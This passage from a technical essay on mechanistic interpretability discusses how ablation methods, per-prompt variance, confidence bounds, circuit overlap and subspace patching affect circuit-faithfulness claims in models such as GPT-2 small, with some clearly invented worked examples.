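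*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model, even though it seems the most natural replacement value. A component may never output a value close to zero. Zero ablation can also considerably reduce the norm of the residual stream, and Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-160M for which this sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

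*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output does damage: deletion, which removes the information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with information elsewhere in the network. If a researcher replaces an S-inhibition head's output with one from a sentence that repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the model loses the information that John occurs twice and also receives a signal that Mary does. The equation fitted to Wang and colleagues' results indicates how much spoofing can add to the damage, since randomizing the position signal causes a loss of 2.31 logits and inverting it causes a loss of 4.62.

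To estimate how much of a score comes from spoofing, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They measured damage as the difference between the ablated and original predictions. The optimal constant does the least damage of any constant, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

| Replacement value | Damage for the median component, relative to optimal ablation |
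|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times |
| Value on a random prompt from the task | 5.6 times |
| Average over the task | 3.0 times |
| Value on the same sentence with unrelated names | 1.1 times |

A component that seems essential under zero ablation could thus seem unimportant under optimal ablation. The choice of method also affects results for whole circuits. When an algorithm optimized circuits of 1,000 edges for each method, the remaining error was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

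Optimal ablation is also biased, because its constant can supply anything that all the prompts have in common. If a head produced the same output on every prompt, the best constant would be that output, and the head would appear to do nothing even if the model depended on that output. On a more varied set of prompts, where no single constant could replace its output, the same head would look active.

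Ahmad and colleagues show that even one replacement value can amount to a different intervention on each prompt. On their scale, replacing a neuron's activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. The following invented numbers compare two pairs of statements:

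| Activation on the statement and its partner | Dose when v = 0 | Dose when v = 2.1, the average over the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 2.1 and 1.9 | −20 | 1 |

For the first pair, mean ablation removes almost the whole signal. For the second, it leaves the activation unchanged, so the neuron seems to have no effect. Zero ablation overshoots the partner's value in both cases, and by far more in the second. If the new prompts contain more pairs like the second, the average score will change even though the method stays the same.

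Published faithfulness scores vary for similar reasons. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit is less faithful when they ablate the remaining heads with resampled activations instead of averages. Its faithfulness also rises steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used averages and measured a gap of 0.46 logits between this circuit and the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual corrupted prompts and measured a gap of 1.44 logits, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

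### Interactions as evidence about the mechanism

Interactions can also reveal how a mechanism works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for studying them instead of trying to eliminate them, and their results for single heads in GPT-2 small support this.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
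| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The name movers can make the right answer more likely on their own, so restoring one helps even in a corrupted run. Corrupting one in a clean run does little harm because the rest of the model offsets the loss. The induction, duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads contribute only when other heads are also working. No name occurs twice in the corrupted prompts, so restoring a signal about a repeated name does little. Researchers who used only denoising would therefore miss these heads, and they would underrate the name movers if they used only noising.

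Cross-interactions can show which heads depend on each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. In all 36 pairs, corrupting one head made the other matter less, as expected if the nine heads pass their signal to the S-inhibition heads.

Gong and colleagues used the same idea to search for backups. They measured how much each head's ablation effect grew after they removed the name movers. A known backup head ranked above a random other head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance. So the response depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. The method is much less precise outside this well-known circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its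 rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of repair.

The sign of a single head's interaction is also ambiguous. It is positive both for the heads that supply information to the S-inhibition heads and for the negative name movers, although the two groups relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values because earlier work had established what each head does. They caution that an interaction may combine several relationships in models whose functions are spread over many components.

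Still, measuring in both directions narrows the possible explanations for an intermediate recovery. If denoising restores much of the score and noising removes little, another route can produce the answer, so the model may be mixing mechanisms or have a backup. If noising removes much and denoising restores little, the component is probably one step in a chain, and the low recovery doesn't indicate that the model uses it only weakly.

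If noising and denoising give the same intermediate score, interactions are unlikely to be the cause, but the choice of prompts may be. When the corrupted prompts swap the two names, the two methods rank the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, yet noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of these, head 5.5, ranks second in the model when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names instead.

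## Whether an intermediate score holds for each input or only on average

An average recovery of 0.5 can come from prompts that each score about 0.5, or from prompts that score close to 0 or 1. In this invented example, a researcher patches the same heads on two sets of 200 prompts and counts the prompts at each level of recovery:

| Recovery | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
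| Prompts in set A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts in set B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Both sets have a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.09 in set A, where the mean describes a typical prompt well, and 0.48 in set B, where every prompt's score is at least 0.4 from the mean.

Set B rules out the heads accounting for about half of the model's behavior on every prompt. It fits switching, and the researcher can check what the 100 low-scoring prompts have in common. But the experiment's design could also have caused the split. If half of the corrupted prompts left the heads' input unchanged, the patch would have no effect on those prompts, however much the model relies on the heads.

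The single peak in set A is less conclusive. It is still consistent with graded use of the mechanism alongside contributions from other parts of the model, with mixing, with a second pathway, or with a switch on all 200 prompts to a different mechanism that shares enough parts with the original to produce an intermediate score.

### Small gaps and extreme scores

A histogram like this needs a separate ratio for each prompt, and that ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. Suppose a patch always falls one logit short of the clean score. If the clean and corrupted scores are 8 logits apart, the recovery is 7/8, or 0.88. If they are only 0.1 logits apart, the patched score is 0.9 logits below the corrupted score, and the recovery is −0.9/0.1 = −9.

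One such prompt can distort an average. If 99 prompts have a gap of 8 and one has a gap of 0.1, the mean of the 100 recoveries is 0.78. Averaging the scores first and dividing afterwards gives 0.87, because

ratio of the averages = Σ gᵢrᵢ / Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gap on prompt i and rᵢ its recovery. This version weights each prompt by its gap, so prompts on which the gap is tiny hardly count.

Wang and colleagues averaged before taking the ratio, while *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a ratio for each pair of prompts and then averages the ratios. Miller and colleagues tried both methods on the indirect-object circuit in 2024, and averaging the ratios gave substantially higher faithfulness. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were higher for sentences that begin with the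 repeated name. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt to rule out averaging across prompts as the cause. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, the faithfulness in GPT-2 small differed from the ideal value of 1 by as much as 20. The worst values came from prompts with almost no gap, where the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller than elsewhere. Small gaps explain the extreme scores, but they can't explain a recovery of 0 on a prompt with a gap of 8.

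Their results also suggest how graded use could lower recovery. When the model responds weakly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much less, while minor edges contribute almost as much as before. Suppose a circuit contributes 3.6 logits on a strong prompt and everything outside it contributes 0.4, for a faithfulness of 0.9. If the circuit contributes only 0.6 on a weak prompt and the rest still contributes 0.4, faithfulness falls to 0.6, though no second mechanism has taken over.

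Plotting the logits that a patch restores against the gap helps because it avoids dividing one by the other. Prompts like those in set A would lie around one line with a slope of 0.5, and those in set B around two lines with slopes near 0 and 1. Prompts with small gaps would sit near the origin, where they can't dominate the plot.

### Grouping prompts by the edges they use

If the scores split, the researcher still has to find out which prompts belong together. Rai and colleagues, who compared handwritten variants of the same task, also developed a method called DCD-Cluster that groups prompts without knowing the variants:

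1. For each prompt, estimate how much every edge contributes to the output. This gives a list of about 10,000 scores for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Turn the scores into ones and zeros by marking the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
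4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that places each one in the cluster with the nearest centre.
5. Search for one circuit in each cluster.
6. Score every circuit on each held-out prompt, including prompts from the other clusters, and compare the pattern with circuits from random groups.

In GPT-2 small, the method sorted a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts into seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The sequence-completion circuits scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks because each group contained both.

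Results were less clear for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues first looked at seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit had worked on the other's prompts. In these pairs, 100% of the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But only four of the seven pairs showed a clear division in faithfulness, with different circuits covering different variants, and random groups also showed a division in two pairs. For pairs outside these seven, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

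Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, since the method relies on the assumption that edge scores reflect how the model works. For variants of one task, they set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. K-means divides prompts into the specified number of groups even if the prompts vary smoothly, so the evidence for separate mechanisms has to come from step 6.

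Wu and colleagues provide independent evidence for such groups. They traced circuits for single subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits formed two groups, each corresponding to a different set of sentence templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

### How much single edges vary

Attribution scores are averages of values that vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every edge separately on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean.

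That figure gives a rough idea of how often an edge could be completely inactive. If an edge had the same effect on a share p of the prompts and no effect on the rest, its coefficient of variation would be

√((1 − p)/p)

This coefficient is 1 when the edge works on half the prompts and 0.5 when it works on 80%. A typical edge therefore doesn't behave like the heads in set B, although a coefficient of 0.5 could also result from smooth variation across all prompts.

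Fast approximations make it harder to tell whether an intermediate score holds for each input or only on average. With edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect from gradients, the coefficient of variation often exceeded 1. An edge with fairly steady effects can therefore appear to matter on only some prompts. DCD-Cluster uses a related, more accurate method, but its clusters may still partly reflect estimation error.

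Whole circuits also vary with the inputs. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, however, so the apparent conflict with the template groups that Wu and colleagues found may not be real.

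*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are highly consistent within most tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are much less so. Whether a mechanism looks stable or intermittent across prompts could therefore also depend on the size of the units used to describe it.

### Worst cases and wrong answers

A circuit can match the model on nearly every prompt and still omit something that matters on a few. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for three published circuits. The tasks were identifying an indirect object, completing a year, and naming the next argument in a Python function's docstring. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts into a million pairs. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs,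 which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year completion | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst indirect-object prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The corrupted prompt can also cause a failure. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to copy an argument name from it.

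Samples of ordinary size can miss rare failures. If a failure affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing no example of it (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Bounding a percentile can take fewer prompts. The largest score from just 59 random prompts has about a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 scores fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

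Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes is a more specific test. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split prompts by whether the full model answered correctly and measured how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 indirect-object prompts. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit and the automatically discovered circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors.

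The manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it reproduced just 15.2% of the model's errors and chose the right name on the rest. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so the circuit and the model still agreed on almost 99% of prompts overall.

One objection is that models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by an equally small margin. On multiple-choice science questions, some of the gaps disappeared. One Llama circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers. On the indirect-object task, the gaps remained in every configuration.

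They then extended the manual circuit by restoring head outputs at 63 combinations of head and position, chosen to recover errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93%. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41% of the errors.

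The extension reproduced 137 errors, most of which depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the correct name on 107 of these prompts. The object affects the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers towards the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. On these prompts, the original circuit's heads still determine the answer, but they receive additional input from components outside the circuit.

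A circuit can reproduce a model's errors at a higher rate than its correct answers. Under mean ablation, an automatically discovered docstring circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### What confidence intervals can add

A correct description of 200 prompts may not hold for the next 200. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate of a population mean. The researcher must first state which prompts and interventions the claim covers. Asiaee then clips each recovery to the range from 0 to 1, so that a value of −9 counts as 0 and one prompt can no longer dominate the mean. But clipping also counts a patch that overshoots the clean score as a perfect recovery.

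If the researcher fixes the number of prompts n in advance, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured mean with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, this is ±0.10. The guarantee doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to pass as a finding.

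A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving intervals that are all valid at once, however often someone checks the results. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. At 200 prompts, the margin roughly doubles to ±0.19. Another version uses the variation in the scores to narrow the interval, so it would need fewer prompts for set A than for set B. On indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, Asiaee obtained margins of about ±0.005 with this version after 2,000 prompts, compared with ±0.07 for the simple one. Certifying that a circuit of 13 heads has an average recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 prompts with this version and 1,875 with the simple one.

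Researchers who test many components also need to correct for the number of tests. With separate 95% intervals for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about seven could miss the true value by chance. Dividing the allowed error rate δ by the number of heads keeps the chance of any miss below 5%. The method also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to match the original population.

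These guarantees apply to the mean, so sets A and B could both receive a certificate for an average near 0.5. But the method accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a researcher could instead score each prompt 1 if its recovery lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The mean would then be the share of prompts with an intermediate recovery, which is 100% in set A and 0% in set B. Two hundred prompts are more than enough to establish that difference.

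## Whether the same components do the same work on different inputs

A search on new prompts can return the heads of a known circuit even when the model has not reused the mechanism, because those heads can receive different information and produce a different result. The search can also return other heads when the model has not switched to a different mechanism, because a model can contain many sets of edges that perform a task equally well.

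### A circuit that outperforms the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts where its algorithm should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. The right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so a procedure that discards every repeated name has none left to output. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times.

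They generated 200 prompts of each type. Faithfulness in their study is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Logit difference of the model | Logit difference of the original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

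The model performs fairly well when both names occur twice, since a logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". But the circuit, which is meant to explain the model's behaviour, performs better than the model itself. Someone who checked only that faithfulness was at least 0.8 would have concluded that the original mechanism is fully active on all three types of prompt.

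The high scores come from the ablation. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, because S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject, "John". It works as follows:

1. In the full model, duplicate-token and induction heads respond to both repetitions, the second "Mary" and the second "John".
2. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replace everything outside it with averages. The circuit comes from prompts that repeat only the subject, so it includes paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the second "Mary".
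3. The ablation therefore deletes the information that "Mary" occurs twice, and only "John" still registers as a repetition.
4. The S-inhibition heads receive this one-sided signal. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much.
5. The name movers, steered away from "John" alone, copy "Mary".

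The difficulty of these prompts lies in choosing between two repeated names, and the ablation makes that choice for the circuit.

To explain the full model's behaviour, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary". This lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621 on the shorter prompts and 0.974 on the longer ones, or 77% and 79% of the model's. The new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges for each extra mention. The edge overlap is therefore 92% (110/120) for the shorter prompts and 85% (110/130) for the longer ones.

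These edge figures partly reflect the procedure, which built the new circuits by adding to the old one. The evidence for the heads depends less on that procedure. When the researchers measured the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to be grouped with them.

The model reuses every head in the mechanism, but the S-inhibition heads now also receive a signal that steers the name movers away from the right answer. On the shorter prompts, the model's logit difference falls to 61% of its usual value. If this drop reflected graded use, with the mechanism running at 61% of its strength, amplifying the mechanism would improve the answer. But amplifying the S-inhibition heads would strengthen the signals against both names, so it might not help at all.

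### Different edges, same answers

Low overlap is equally hard to interpret. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that perform the indirect-object task while every other edge carries zeros. After finding one set, they searched again, with a penalty for each edge reused from that set.

Two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, yet each set ranks the right name above the wrong one on all the test prompts. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap is small but about double what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On several grammatical tasks and a Python docstring task, pairs of sets overlapped by 5 to 11%, with accuracies above 91%. Across 20 runs of the indirect-object search, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one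 set, but only 11 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist and are active when the model runs normally. Their results support a weaker claim, that many sets of edges are sufficient for the task. Removing the first set of the pair lowers accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 93% of the second set's edges remain. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sets, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second set unless their values are set to zero.

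The smallest set found has three edges and still reaches 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7, then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the right answer's logit. Nothing in the three-edge circuit directs the head's attention, so it presumably gives every token the same weight. If it lowers the logit of each name it reads, the logit for "John" falls further than the logit for "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then reach the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and would poorly describe how the full model does the task.

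When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on prompts in both name orders, so the edges may be needed to handle both. The search did find accurate circuits for each name order separately. But that accuracy is weak evidence that they perform the original task, because a circuit can be right on every prompt in a single name order by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting a repetition.

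The overlap between circuits from different searches also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit must reproduce. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of indirect-object circuits overlapped by only 0.06 when the circuits had only to favour the right name. When they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the minimum overlap rose to 0.34. A stricter criterion therefore reduces the variety among circuits but doesn't eliminate it.

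In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could run every possible subnetwork on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average.

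They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement their intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first", which have different intermediate values. The search found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such mappings, so a perfect score on patching experiments did not identify the algorithm.

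The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so these results don't predict how many explanations a circuit in a language model has. XOR also has only four input combinations, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail.

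### Swapping signals between inputs

An interchange intervention between two kinds of input tests more directly whether a component does the same work on both. For example, suppose the S-inhibition heads signal that the first name is the repeated one. If they do the same work on both kinds of input, that signal should redirect the name movers just as well when it is patched in from a sentence with a different structure. Swaps between sentences with the same structure give the baseline success rate.

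Bayat Makou and colleagues made this comparison for word frequency, and the two success rates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers never carried over the answer, so success was not automatic. But each swap tests the signal at only one point, and two different computations could produce the same signal there, so it is worth repeating the test at several stages.

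A swap can also work by creating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches only one direction of an activation. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

patched = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in B.

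Suppose that a component's activation has just two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let the activation be (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and let the effect on the output equal the second coordinate. A search for a direction that changes the output could return v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two. Then p_A is 1/√2 and p_B is −1/√2, so

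patched = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| What the researcher patches | Activation after the patch | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along v makes the component look responsible for the difference between the two prompts, even though it contributes nothing on either. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected coordinate to activate the dormant one. The patched activation, (0, 1), is at right angles to both original activations, and the model produces nothing like it on either prompt.

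Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by gradient descent, to look for a direction that makes the model behave as if the two names were swapped. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and above 100%, the model favours the wrong one.

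| What the researchers patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The other two rows are evidence against reading the 46.7% as a sign that the MLP layer is partly involved in tracking name order. Most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer does not help. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

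All three patches have similar effects in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because information from earlier layers must pass through it to reach later ones, so a signal can't bypass the patch. They also found dormant pathways in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, where patching along one direction in an MLP layer could change the answer but patching the layer's whole activation had almost no effect.

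According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in a 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues was that explanations from distributed alignment search can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to steer the model. But it doesn't help determine whether a component does the same work on two kinds of input, because a direction can control the output through a pathway that was inactive in both ordinary runs.

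### Changing the words or the structure

Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that dissimilar circuits carry out the same mechanism, while Rai and colleagues found circuits that often fail on another version of the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the prompt's structure, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the prompt's complexity, syntax or domain. Both studies found broad transfer in copying and sequence completion, where their tasks are most similar.

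Their overlap figures would suggest the opposite conclusions. The overlap between frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B is only 0.37, lower than the median of 0.45 for Rai and colleagues' seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. The search methods and models differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show that overlap alone is weak evidence of whether components do the same work on different inputs.

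The standard for judging transfer also differs between studies. In a side experiment with Pythia-160M, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt by removing the ten unrelated words between the two copies of the sequence.

| Circuit | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| From standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

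Bayat Makou and colleagues compare each circuit's accuracy on the other prompts with its accuracy on its own prompts. By that measure, 96.7% of the accuracy transfers. Rai and colleagues use a single set of prompts and compare the circuit found on those prompts with a circuit found on different ones. By that measure, the short-prompt circuit is 12 points less accurate on standard prompts than the standard-prompt circuit, and the pair would probably count as a one-way transfer.

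Circuits also transfer unevenly between word-frequency bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words score 92.1% on prompts with more common words, while circuits for more common words score only 71.7% on prompts with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rarer words. Their stronger evidence for a single mechanism is that the extra edges improve performance nearly equally in all bands. Rai and colleagues did not run a comparable test on their 86 one-way pairs, so some of those could also share one mechanism.

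The disagreement may also come from the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG, the method that Rai and colleagues used, on the copying task. At the same circuit size, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. If EAP-IG also misses important edges in larger models, a circuit could fail on a new variant because the search left out edges that both variants need. However, Rai and colleagues measured logit differences rather than accuracy, and most of their circuits score well on the variant they were found on.

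For comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which the mechanisms certainly differ. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and that memorized answers depended on MLP layers. The circuits for the two tasks had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one task did not contribute to the other.

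Rai and colleagues' circuits for addition and entity binding resemble this case. Their seven pairs of variants within a task don't, because a circuit found on one variant still works fairly well on the other. The two variants may therefore differ in one step of a mechanism and share the rest. Adding each variant's own edges to the shared edges would test this. The difference is real if the added edges help only the variant they came from.

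### Heads, edges, signals and algorithms

Whether two inputs use "the same mechanism" also depends on the level at which the mechanism is described. The table compares three cases: the prompts of Nainani and colleagues, the two name orders that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, and the copying prompts with common and rare words.

| Level | Both names repeated | Two name orders | Common and rare words |
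|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | All 26 heads reappear. | Name mover 9.9 takes part in both. | At least 85% of the main copying mechanism is common to all conditions. |
| Edges | The overlap is 92%. | The circuits form two groups. | The overlap is 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. |
| Signals | The S-inhibition heads receive signals about two names instead of one. | Head 9.9 receives different signals. | The final states are interchangeable in the four larger models. |
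| Algorithm | Discarding repeated names no longer gives an answer. | Output the name that occurs once. | Copy the word that followed the sequence before. |

A researcher who checks only which heads are involved would report reuse in all three cases, while one who compares signals would report a change in the first two. Both can be right, so anyone claiming reuse needs to say whether they mean the heads or the signals. The list of heads may be enough to predict which ablations will disrupt the model, but predicting its answer when both names occur twice requires knowing what information the heads receive.

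Even within one level, researchers must decide which differences count. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes circuits that match colours with shapes. Models trained only on text match them by position. In models also trained on images, the circuit copies the colour into the vector for the shape and retrieves the pair by its content. One version uses the colour as the retrieval key and another uses the shape. The paper treats these two versions as variants of a single symbolic circuit because both transfer content instead of position, but they would count as two circuits if classified by key.

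The same algorithm can also run at different depths on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues decoded a prediction from the intermediate state at each layer of their models. The prediction settled 78 to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61 to 72% of the way through for common words. A researcher who patched at a fixed layer three quarters of the way through might therefore recover the full answer on common words but only part of it on rare ones, even though both use the same mechanism.

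## What an intermediate activation of a feature shows

For a single feature, partial activation means a medium value. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might reach 10 on texts about the bridge and 4 on a new text. The new text may mention the bridge only in passing, or may be about something else that also activates the feature. Either way, the value alone doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's answer.

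### How an autoencoder assigns the value

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released in March of that year. The autoencoders compute each feature's value as

f = ReLU(w · x + b)

where x is the model's activation, w is a direction that the autoencoder has learned for this feature, and b is a constant. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a negative b acts as a threshold.

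Anything that overlaps with w adds to the result, so different texts can produce the same value for different reasons. In this invented example, b is −2:

| What the text contains | w · x | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A weak instance: the bridge, mentioned once in a list of sights | 6 | 4 |
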